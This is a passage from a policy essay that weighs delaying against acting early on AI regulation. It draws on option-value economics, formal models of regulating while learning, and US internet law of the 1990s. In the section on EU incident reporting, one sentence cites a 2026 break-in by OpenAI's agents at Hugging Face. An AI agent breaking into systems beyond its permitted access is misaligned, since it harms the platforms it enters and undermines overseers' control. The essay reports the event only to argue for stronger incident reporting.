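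That rule allows irreversible decisions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as reducing a project's benefits, which may still exceed its costs.

Pollution rules are closer to AI law, because both the rule and the harm can be hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that the first kind of irreversibility is a reason to wait and the second is a reason to act early. Power stations forced to install equipment that cleans their smoke can't get the money back if the pollution proves harmless, but some pollution can stay in the air for decades.

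In one of Pindyck's examples, a $2 billion rule would end emissions of a pollutant that does $20 of damage per ton each year. A standard cost-benefit test would favour the rule once the damage reached $16, but when future damage is very uncertain, it is better to wait until the damage reaches $32. If the pollutant never dispersed, that threshold would fall to about $21. These results assume that none of the rule's costs can be recovered, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme.

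### The argument for delaying AI rules

In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Rinehart argues that rushing to keep up with the technology risks getting the rules wrong, and that it is often better to wait and see where problems arise. On this view, a regulator holds a "real option", which is the right but not the duty to act later. Passing a rule uses up that option, so the rule should be worth more than the flexibility lost.

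Rinehart also denies that waiting leaves AI unregulated. By early 2025 the federal government had issued more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and existing law covered consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination. For existential risks, Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention. A longer version, The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, criticises bills then pending in Texas and Virginia. It cites the analyst Dean Ball's warning that developers would have to update compliance documents after every substantial change to a model, which happens almost monthly.

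The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also uses the term "option value" to defend what it calls strategic forbearance. Its main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people on board private spacecraft, although the agency still licensed launches and protected the public on the ground. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping a thriving industry grow.

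The credit may be too generous, because the ban concerned people on board and most flights carry nobody. GAO counted 112 commercial space operations without people on board in 2023 and 12 with them. The ban also shows how a temporary delay can last. Congress set it for eight years and has extended it several times, most recently to January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. In 2023 the FAA, which opposed another extension, estimated that it would need about five years to publish a final rule once the ban ended (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If that estimate still holds in 2028, the first rule will come in about 2033, 29 years after Congress imposed the ban. Unlike victims of AI fraud, space tourists agree to the risk, and they are few, which is partly why the delay has been tolerable.

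The spaceflight example supports one part of ICLE's argument, that a regulator can prepare while it waits. GAO found that the FAA had set up a committee with industry to discuss future rules and was recruiting staff, though it had trouble hiring.

### What delay can make permanent

The comparison with finance leaves out the losses that waiting can cause. Investors know that they miss a share's dividends while they hold only an option to buy it. When a government waits to regulate AI, the losses fall on the people whom AI harms in the meantime rather than on the government.

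In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser compare waiting for certainty to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They reject the assumption that a government has only one chance to regulate, though they admit that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests changing them.

Delay can also change who has power over the next law. An essay in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest warns that waiting too long could create newly rich technology owners who are ready to capture the regulatory process. A later legislature would then be less likely to use its legal powers, even if those powers hadn't changed. Early rules can also entrench large companies, because small ones find compliance harder to afford. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites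 a study of 61 countries that found firms heavily exposed to the European Union's privacy law lost an average of 8% of their profits. Small technology firms suffered more, while large providers of IT services showed no significant decline. The risk of entrenchment is therefore a reason to exempt small firms from early rules, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt those rules.

The Brookings article adds that uncertainty about future rules discourages investment, since firms put off commitments they cannot reverse. Rinehart accepts that a regulator's option to wait creates uncertainty for companies, but thinks a poorly designed law would be worse.

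The most practical reply, made by Winter and Bullock (2026) in *Radical Optionality*, is that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. It might then regulate too harshly, or so incompetently that it burdens industry without protecting anyone.

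Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that early substantive rules often fail. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They differ from Rinehart mainly on what a government should do while it waits.

### A two-period example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an AI threat is real with probability 0.2. If it is real, it causes harm of 20 in period one and 100 in period two. A rule prevents all the harm while it is in force, but it costs 15 a period and nobody can repeal it. At the end of period one, everyone learns whether the threat is real. Harms and costs count equally in both periods.

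| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now | 15 + 15 | 30 |
| Never act | 0.2 × (20 + 100) | 24 |
| Wait, and act only if the threat is real | 0.2 × (20 + 15) | 7 |
| The same, with an unprepared government | 0.2 × (20 + 15 + 80) | 23 |
| Spend 4 on capacity, then wait and act only if the threat is real | 4 + 0.2 × (20 + 15) | 11 |

The first three rows contain Rinehart's argument. A legislature that acts now pays for the rule twice, despite an 80% chance that the threat does not exist. One that waits pays nothing if there is no threat. If the threat is real, the waiting legislature suffers the early harm of 20 and then pays 15 to avoid the harm of 100.

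Waiting costs 17 less than never acting, and most of that saving comes from learning. A legislature that could wait but would learn nothing should still pass the rule in period two, since the rule's cost of 15 is less than the expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Its total cost would be 0.2 × 20 + 15 = 19. Being able to postpone the rule therefore saves 5, and learning saves another 12, the quasi-option value. Fisher called this measure formally equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The quasi-option value includes only the gain from learning, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net gain from waiting, here the full 17.

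In the fourth row, a government that has made no preparations can prevent only 20% of the harm in period two, perhaps because it has nobody who can enforce the rule. If the threat is real, the country suffers 20 in period one, then pays 15 for the rule and still suffers 80 in period two. The expected cost of waiting is 23, barely less than that of never acting. Spending 4 on capacity during period one lowers the expected total to 11.

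Capacity is worth up to 16 in this example, the difference between 23 and 7, because its value is limited by the harm that preparation prevents (0.2 × 80). The example therefore doesn't support Winter and Bullock's claim that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping their options open. Much larger stakes would justify much more spending, but the same calculation would still apply. Similarly, in Tewari's model of companies adopting AI (*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, 2026), a small pilot project is better than waiting exactly when the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

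Bullock (2026) describes a libertarian objection, that a government with new powers will soon find reasons to use them. If a government that built capacity always passed the rule in period two, whatever it had learned, the total cost would be 4 + 0.2 × 20 + 15 = 23, the same as waiting unprepared. Premature use of the new powers would therefore have to be certain to cancel the whole benefit of building capacity. The objection would be stronger if a needless rule cost more than 15, for example by blocking valuable products.

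If the first-period harm is 200 instead of 20, passing the rule now still costs 30, but building capacity first costs 4 + 0.2 × (200 + 15) = 47. Waiting is worse here because most of the harm occurs before the legislature has its answer.

This result relies on the weak assumption that a rule passed now works perfectly, although the same government is unprepared a period later. If its early rule prevented only 20% of the harm in both periods, acting now would cost 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 × (200 + 100) = 78. Acting now costs less than building capacity first only if the early rule prevents at least 72% of the harm. A government without experts may manage that with a simple measure, such as stopping the sale of one product, but probably not with a licensing system that depends on difficult tests.

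### What the answer depends on

With the original harms, building capacity first gives an unprepared government the lowest expected loss if the probability is between 5% and about 74%. If the first-period harm is 200, passing the rule now has a lower expected loss than building capacity first once the probability exceeds about 12%, provided that the rule works at once. The size of the harm that occurs before the government learns more can therefore matter more than the probability.

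The ability to repeal a rule also favours acting early. If the legislature could drop the rule after learning that the threat was not real, acting now would cost 15 + 0.2 × 15 = 18 instead of 30. Acting now would then be better than building capacity first when the first-period harm exceeds 55, compared with 115 for a permanent rule. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, has the same effect if the legislature lets unnecessary rules lapse. An essay in Lawfare recommends limiting how long AI laws last, out of concern that regulatory mistakes will become hard to reverse, though it adds that doing nothing may be best.

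Preparation helps only if it finishes in time. If capacity took two periods to build instead of one, spending 4 on it would not help in period two, and the total cost would be 4 + 23 = 27, which is worse than never acting. The FAA's estimate of five years for one rule suggests that a government could easily fail to prepare for AI in time.

The remaining condition is that waiting must provide new information. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information available without starting a project from information that only the project provides. Scientists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without clearing it, but an oil company must drill to learn whether there is oil under the seabed. When only the project can provide the information, the case for starting on a small scale is stronger.

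Both kinds of information matter for AI law. Government scientists can test models for dangerous abilities without passing any restrictions. But nobody can learn whether inspectors can enforce a rule until they have tried, so a legislature can learn things from a small early rule that it cannot learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann also stress that somebody usually has to pay for the research that produces information. Rinehart's preference for detection over prevention is therefore partly an argument for spending money now. Even good detection may not be enough for existential risks, since a catastrophe discovered after it has begun may be too late to stop.

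Economists of climate change find a similar pattern. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best choice if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action becomes more valuable if they learn slowly and the climate might suddenly pass a tipping point. On this reasoning, the evidence dilemma favours early action against AI threats that could suddenly become severe.

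### Harms that give no clear signal

The example assumes that period one ends with a definite answer. A cyberattack on a hospital might provide one, but a gradual loss of human skills or a slow shift of power to a few companies might never produce an event that settles the argument. Waiting can look like the ideal response to such harms because little happens in the first period.

Suppose a prepared government notices a real threat only half the time. If the threat is real, the cost is 20 + 15 = 35 when the government notices and 20 + 100 = 120 when it does not, for an average of 77.5. Building capacity first then costs 4 + 0.2 × 77.5 = 19.5, compared with 11 when the signal is reliable. A quiet first period is also weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the probability that the threat is real only from 20% to about 11%. If the harm gives no signal, that probability stays at 20% however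 many quiet years pass.

For some slow problems, more time may not bring a clear answer. Pindyck saw little evidence that uncertainty about the costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction would eventually disappear. The OECD chapter concludes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A legislature in that position should decide using the odds it has. In the example, that means passing the rule in period two, or earlier if the first-period harm, weighted by its probability, were larger than the rule's cost.

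Laws that collect evidence can miss slow harms too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could comply fully without reporting that its users were becoming dependent on its product, unless that dependence had led to a recognisable incident.

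Regulators may not hear about even sudden events. The EU wrote its definition of a reportable incident for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when it added rules for general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI argues that regulators need to interpret the definition broadly so that companies report events like the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legislators who wait for evidence need to check which harms their reporting system would reveal.

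For slow harms, regular measurement is more useful than incident reports. An agency could, for instance, survey the same workers or schoolchildren every year and track the market shares of AI developers. The surveys would have to begin before AI use became universal, because after that there would be few non-users left to compare with, and nobody could collect the missing data later. The legislature could also set a date to vote on a rule, using whatever evidence it has by then, so that the lack of a dramatic event does not become a reason to wait indefinitely.

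## Economic models of regulating a technology while learning about it

The two-period example assumed that everyone learns after one period whether the threat is real, whatever the legislature does. Several economists have built models of AI regulation whose conclusions depend on that assumption. It can be right to hold a technology back for decades if people learn about its dangers simply as time passes, but to spread it faster if they learn only by using it.

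### Learning that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, in which case a disaster will strike at some unknown date. Every sector using it at that point suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. As long as no disaster happens, people grow more confident that none is coming.

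A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds the loss it should expect from a disaster this year:

extra output > chance the technology is harmful × chance a disaster comes this year if it is × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

At first the new technology is barely better than the old one and the chance of harm is high, so nobody should switch. The least dangerous sectors adopt it first, and adoption speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

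In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back to the old one. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

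A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly in some sectors, mainly dangerous ones, for two reasons. Damage grows with capability, so a disaster would be worse. And when benefits will keep growing far into the future, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of them. On the same figures, the safest sectors would switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one. Where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement always justifies faster adoption.

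The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on how soon a disaster would appear. If it would take two years on average instead of 20, the formula gives full adoption of the slower technology in about 12 years. A legislature could therefore accept the model and still choose a pace that differs from the paper's by a factor of three or more.

Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but setting these taxes requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A uniform tax delays adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator could instead let low-risk sectors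 use the technology freely and make high-risk sectors wait until a set date. The EU's AI Act similarly sets stricter rules for high-risk uses.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society cares only about average results, not about risk itself. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model extinction but not learning, and find that a realistic dislike of risk changes the answer a great deal. Their planner would sacrifice a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might give up the technology altogether if the risk could not fall to zero. That result reverses only if people's wellbeing can keep rising without limit as they get richer.

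The case for slow adoption depends mainly on the assumption that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

### Learning that comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about AI's harms only by using it. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI.

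Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 50. A regulator who cannot learn should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. If the chance is 30%, using AI for one period is worth 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5. Universal use reveals whether AI is harmful, so in the second period people can keep using it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The total is 2, so the early loss is worth accepting for the information. Universal use is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below one in three.

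If nobody can withdraw AI once it is in use, the same policy is worth 2 × −5 = −10. Even limited use is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 23%. Irreversibility also makes optimistic regulators more careful. A regulator who put the chance of harm at 15% would allow universal use if learning were impossible, but should limit first-period use to about 70% if learning is possible.

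Gans compares the effect of learning on first-period adoption under both assumptions.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Slower if they expect AI to do more good than harm; possibly faster if they expect the reverse |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower if they expect AI to do more good than harm; no change if they expect the reverse |

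Each assumption probably holds for some AI risks. Gans notes that laboratory tests work when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials mostly do, but can miss harms that depend on how people respond. Experts can test whether an unreleased model helps a novice make a pathogen, but they cannot find out in a laboratory how a generation of teenagers will come to treat chatbot companions.

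In Gans's model, universal use reveals every harm with certainty. But for harms that give no clear signal, such as a slow loss of skills, faster adoption would add to the damage and officials would learn very little from it.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans considers two competing lines of research, either of which could prove harmful. He finds that it can be better to put more into the leading line, so that its benefits come to exceed its harms, than to follow the usual advice and fund the less popular line as a fallback. He also finds that making firms liable for damage often works better than banning things in advance. But the model assumes that the harm is at most twice the gain from a single improvement, so two improvements can make up for it, which would not be true of a catastrophe.

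### Testing before wide release

A regulator may be able to learn from a technology's use without exposing everyone to it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic about its product than the rest of society. Economists usually recommend taxing harm to others by the amount of the damage. In this model the tax fails because a developer that expects little damage also expects to pay little tax, so it releases the product too widely. A tax based on the regulator's forecast could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator cannot observe that optimism, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

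Their solution has two stages. The regulator either approves the product or orders a test with a maximum number of users. After the test, it approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. When a test is needed, its best size is:

test size = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the population, and κ is the number of testers that would guarantee a useful result. With fewer testers, the chance of a useful result is (testers ÷ κ)^α. Λ is the expected gain per person from having the information later, divided by the expected net harm per tester now. With a population of one million, κ of 10,000, α of 0.5 and Λ of 0.01, the regulator should allow 10,000 × 0.5² = 2,500 testers, which gives a 50% chance of a useful result. If the expected harm per tester doubled, the best number of testers would fall to 625.

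Two assumptions matter most. The first is that withdrawing a product ends its harm, which is plausible for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers but not for an open-weight model. The second is that outcomes should be judged by society's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer is right, the rule will sometimes hold back a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that large companies may capture the regulator, and that testing would require large public spending on computing power and expertise.

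Governments already use a version of this approach called a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on a limited scale under supervision. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had them by the early 2020s. The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2, 2027, a year later than originally planned. *MARLA* (2026) notes that the Act lists evidence-based regulatory learning among the sandboxes' purposes.

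There is more evidence that sandboxes attract investors than that regulators learn much from them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites studies that link sandboxes to more investment in financial technology. It also reports a dispute over whether regulators should relax rules inside a sandbox. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the benefit comes from the test results, so a sandbox that offered exemptions but produced no usable data would not provide that benefit.

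### When firms know more than the regulator

All of these models assume that the regulator knows how learning works. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, drop that assumption. Their regulator has a belief about how likely the technology is to be harmful, but does not know what the firm will discover, how quickly, or whether it can discover anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the maximin rule, which has the best worst-case result across every way the firm might learn.

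The best rule charges the firm a fixed fee to take part, then lets it develop the technology freely up to a hard quota. For example, the quota could limit the computing operations used to train a model or the number of users.

The firm pays nothing extra for each step below the quota because it is always more eager for the technology than the regulator is. If the firm's own results worry it enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too, so it is best not to distort that decision. The firm's wish to continue is much less informative, because the firm may have strong evidence of safety or very little.

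Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second case "weak optimism". Suppose a developer gains 10 from each expansion of an AI system if the system is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful. The developer will expand whenever the chance of harm is below 25%. Society also gains 10 from a safe expansion but loses 190 from a harmful one, so expansion benefits society on average only if the chance of harm is below 5%. Both initially put that chance at 20%. Each year, a harmful system has a 20% chance of causing a visible disaster.

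After one quiet year, the chance that the system is harmful falls to about 17%. It takes seven quiet years to fall below 5%. Meanwhile, the developer keeps expanding and grows more confident each year, even though the first expansion alone has an expected value to society of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 190 = −30. The developer does this without lying or ignoring evidence. The absence of a disaster is evidence of safety, but it justifies expansion for the developer well before it does for society.

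In the worst case, the absence of bad news at each step gives the firm just enough confidence to take the next one, and society's possible loss can grow without limit. A constant tax on each step does not prevent this, because some ways of learning would still give the firm the extra reassurance it then needs to continue. A tax that rises steeply enough can prevent it, because it acts almost like a quota.

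If the regulator also learns, it should change the quota, but only when its own beliefs change. In the example, a regulator that watched the system at its existing size would allow expansion after seven years with no sign of harm. If its tests had a 50% chance each year of detecting a harmful system, it could do so after three. Investing in the regulator's expertise can therefore bring a safe technology to the public sooner.

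### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by doing with learning by waiting. Scaling up a technology teaches people about it but may be impossible to undo, while waiting delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other, since some side effects appear only after a technology has operated at a large scale for some time.

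Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator that limits how far a firm may scale a technology in each period and revises the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. The firm may go slower. They prove that no other rule has a better worst case across everything the firm might learn and however much of the harm it might ignore, provided the firm is more willing to take risks than society. A firm that stays below the limit does so because it values being able to avoid a harmful expansion later, and society gains at least as much from that caution because it has more to lose.

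The regulator also has reason to keep to this rule. Economists call a policy time-consistent if its maker would not want to replace it later. Other rules can have an equally good worst case, such as one that pays firms to scale all the way up to the limit. But a regulator would later want to stop those payments, because without them a firm that had received bad news would be more willing to stop early. If the technology grows in a limited number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best possible worst case.

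A speed limit can help for reasons other than learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their result to cases where time lets people make a dangerous technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown, so the value of a month's pause depends on how much safety work people do in that month and how well it turns out. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy that can absorb displacement only at a limited rate. In that economy, some gradual pace is better than instant adoption unless the technology's gains are large enough.

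Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not done significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The absence of observed harm is a fair reason for a regulator to raise its limit if the regulator would have noticed harm. Otherwise, it would produce weak optimism in the regulator as well as the firm.

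### What to regulate first

These economic models favour limiting irreversible actions early, because a limit is useless once a developer has taken such an action, while officials can correct reversible mistakes when they find them. A legislature that followed this reasoning would restrict the release of the most capable open-weight models before writing detailed rules for hiring software, which an employer can switch off.

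The regulator should build its own expertise just as early. An agency that cannot run tests has no basis for raising a limit, so it must either hold back a technology that may be safe or trust the developer. The example of weak optimism shows that trusting the developer is a mistake even when the developer is honest.

The case for leaving detailed conduct rules until later is less direct, because none of these economists compares such rules with caps. Officials usually need to see how people use a product before they can say what its maker should do. Early rules may also be easy to evade. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates markets in which firms search for ways around rules precise enough for a computer to apply. A regulator that learned did less badly on consumer harm than fixed, precise rules, but it changed its rules more often than any other type of regulator. The author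 cautions that the simulated regulator may have had too little training. Frequent changes would still be expensive for real companies, and waiting for better information should reduce the number needed. This is not a reason to delay rules against harms that officials already understand, such as intimate deepfakes.

Gans's work suggests that if a danger appears only in wide use, a tight early cap prevents the learning that would justify lifting it. The speed limit partly avoids this problem because the regulator accounts for the value of learning when setting it. In practice, the regulator would often allow a small, closely monitored release instead of none. But a regulator that fears blame for a disaster more than blame for lost benefits would probably set the limit too low.

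### What the models leave out

Each of these models has one regulator overseeing one technology. A real agency would have to divide its few experts among several risks, and it could not sensibly change its limits on risks the experts had not studied. A limit on the scale of new AI models would also do nothing about fraud committed with existing ones. A legislature therefore still has to rank the risks before it can use any of these results.

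Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out foreign rivals. They analyse one country and say that harms across borders require international cooperation. If a foreign developer scales past a national limit, the country with the limit gives up some of the benefits and may still suffer the disaster. But a country can also learn from how a product turns out abroad, which reduces the disadvantages of waiting when the harms stay where the product is used.

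The economists also assume a regulator who wants what is best for society and keeps the same aims. Time-consistency means that such a regulator would not abandon the speed limit, but it does not protect the limit from lobbying or from new officials who might lift it after an election without any new evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

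Monitoring scale is difficult because it is a single number in the economic models but not in practice. Training computation is fairly easy to count, but it is only a proxy for capability. If developers learned to build a model twice as capable with the same computation, a fixed limit on computation would let capability double. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by adding tools. Counting users works for a service that runs on the developer's computers, but nobody can count the users of an open-weight model.

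*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that developers usually keep their data, model design and training methods private. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rules allow for a firm that hides what it has learned about a technology's dangers, but they only work if the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled the technology up. Otherwise, a developer could disguise its scale and face no effective limit.

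## Early internet law: where restraint held and where it did not

The early internet is a partial test of the argument for delay, because American lawmakers handled its risks in very different ways. Between 1992 and 2000 Congress regulated digital copying, tried to ban indecent material online, shielded websites from lawsuits, and left most questions of privacy and security to industry. No one can know how other laws would have worked, but it is now fairly clear which choices lasted.

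### A copying law that missed the computer

Each time a listener copied an analog tape, the new copy sounded worse. Digital recorders, which reached consumers in the 1980s, removed that limit, and record companies feared piracy on a new scale. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to install a system that blocked copies of copies and to pay a royalty, generally 2% of the wholesale price. The Act also protected people who copied music for their own use.

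In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable MP3 player that held about an hour of music. The record companies sued because Diamond had neither installed the copy-control system nor paid the royalty required by the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), Judge O'Scannlain ruled for a federal appeals court that the Act did not apply. It covered devices that copied from a "digital musical recording", which Congress had defined as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which also holds unrelated programs and data. The Act did not cover the computer either, because copying music was not its main purpose.

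The lower court had objected that any manufacturer could then avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that they might, but thought Congress had created the loophole deliberately. A later court applied the same definition to hard drives in cars, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in love with my car and the digital audio recording device*. That court refused to treat a music-only section of the drive as a separate object.

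Winter and Bullock cite the Act as a failed attempt to regulate in advance. The court record supports them only in part, because Congress had considered computers. The Senate committee wrote in 1992 that the Act would not cover a typical personal computer, though it knew these machines could copy music. It did not foresee the MP3 format, which shrank music files to about a twelfth of their size, or the websites that gave those files away. Congress had tied its rule to one type of machine, so the Act did not apply when copying moved to computers.

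The exemption for personal computers also limited the law's damage, because without it every computer manufacturer would have had to build copying controls into its machines. The law soon protected the record companies very little, but it did not keep the Rio off the market.

### The Communications Decency Act and Section 230

Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Its main provisions made it a crime to send indecent material online to anyone under 18, or to display patently offensive material where minors could see it. The Supreme Court struck these provisions down in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The justices found the terms vague. They also found that the ban would have kept lawful material from adults, because most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age.

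Section 230 of the same law survived because nobody had challenged it. It began as a House amendment in August 1995. According to *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a 2026 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, published on FindLaw, courts had held that online services that voluntarily removed some offensive posts were liable for those they missed. The safest policy was therefore to remove nothing. Congress responded by barring anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts.

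Section 230 was also partly meant to protect children. Congress wanted companies to develop tools that let parents restrict what their children saw, so it removed a legal risk that discouraged them. Section 230 lasted, but the other part of the Act, which addressed the same concern with criminal penalties, did not.

Later in 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online*, another appeals court held that the protection applied even to a service that knew about a harmful post and was slow to remove it. Other courts followed, and a clause that had attracted much less attention than the indecency ban became the basic rule for websites with user posts. The clause has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added one for sex trafficking.

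### Private leadership as the default

On July 1, 1997, five days after the decision in *Reno*, the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the work of 18 federal agencies. A law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), reported that Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge, described it as a commitment by government not to act. In a directive printed in the *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), President Bill Clinton told agency heads to let the private sector lead and to encourage industry to regulate itself.

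The officials' reasoning was close to today's case for delaying AI rules. They thought business models were changing so fast that regulations would probably be outdated by the time they took effect, especially if they named a particular technology. For electronic payments, they preferred to monitor experiments case by case, and accepted that the government might have to protect consumers later.

*A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the Clinton administration's 1997 policy paper, treated taxes and tariffs as urgent. It called for other countries to agree quickly on a tariff-free internet, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". The administration understood that an early policy creates people who will defend it, but it did not apply that reasoning to privacy, where companies would come to depend on collecting personal data.

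| Problem | White House position in 1997 | What followed by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's data | Industry should act promptly, or government might | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 |
| Copyright | New law to carry out two treaties | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 |
| Taxes | No new taxes on internet commerce | Three-year ban in 1998 on some state and local taxes |
| Indecent material | Filtering software and voluntary ratings | Narrower criminal ban in 1998, which courts blocked |
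| Adults' privacy | Self-regulation, with a promise to reconsider if it failed | No general federal law |
| Security | Voluntary, market-driven systems | No general federal law |

### Why children's data and copyright came first

Few people objected to protecting children's data. Officials wrote that children might not understand what they were giving away and that parents should be able to choose. The United States already had rules on advertising to children, backed by research on their vulnerability to it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. This duty fits Curl and Rozenshtein's conditions for an effective rule fairly well, since the websites are usually identifiable and an official can check whether they ask for consent.

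Copyright owners were well organised. According to O'Scannlain, around half a dozen record companies controlled about 90% of the distribution of recorded music in the United States, and they estimated that they lost $300 million a year to ordinary piracy. Two treaties from December 1996 gave Congress a reason to legislate and an outline to follow. The White House also thought copyright would support commerce, because sellers would stay offline if others could steal their work. The 1998 law banned tools for breaking digital locks. It also protected online services from copyright claims over users' uploads if they removed the material after a complaint.

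Adults' privacy lacked these advantages. The loss to each person was small and hard to see, while the rules would have affected almost every company online. The White House expected companies to disclose what they collected and customers to choose accordingly. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, held four days of hearings on self-regulation and privacy tools in June 1997. The administration promised to reconsider if private efforts failed, but it didn't set a date or say how it would measure failure. The promise therefore fell short of a trigger rule, which needs both a condition and a consequence.

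On security, the officials gave much of their attention to encryption. They worried that criminals would use it to hide evidence, and they promoted systems for recovering lost or hidden keys. They left most other protection of computers and customer data to the market.

Lawmakers began mostly with problems that had a recognisable victim and existing law they could extend. This was a sensible way to choose the first laws, but the problems they put off did not become easier to solve. Congress had still not passed a general consumer privacy law by 2025, and by then much of the industry made its money from personal data.

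The children's law has lasted well. In August 2026, 29 states were using it against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for allegedly collecting children's data illegally (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Meta settled during the trial and agreed to make sweeping changes to both platforms (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). The judge soon approved the $17.1 billion deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

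The states sued Meta under their own consumer protection laws as well as the 1998 law, so the settlement is not a measure of what the 1998 law achieved. They needed the state laws for their broader complaint that Meta had designed its apps to keep minors hooked. The 1998 law does little about that, because it is about consent to data collection and applies only to children under 13.

### Credit and blame for restraint
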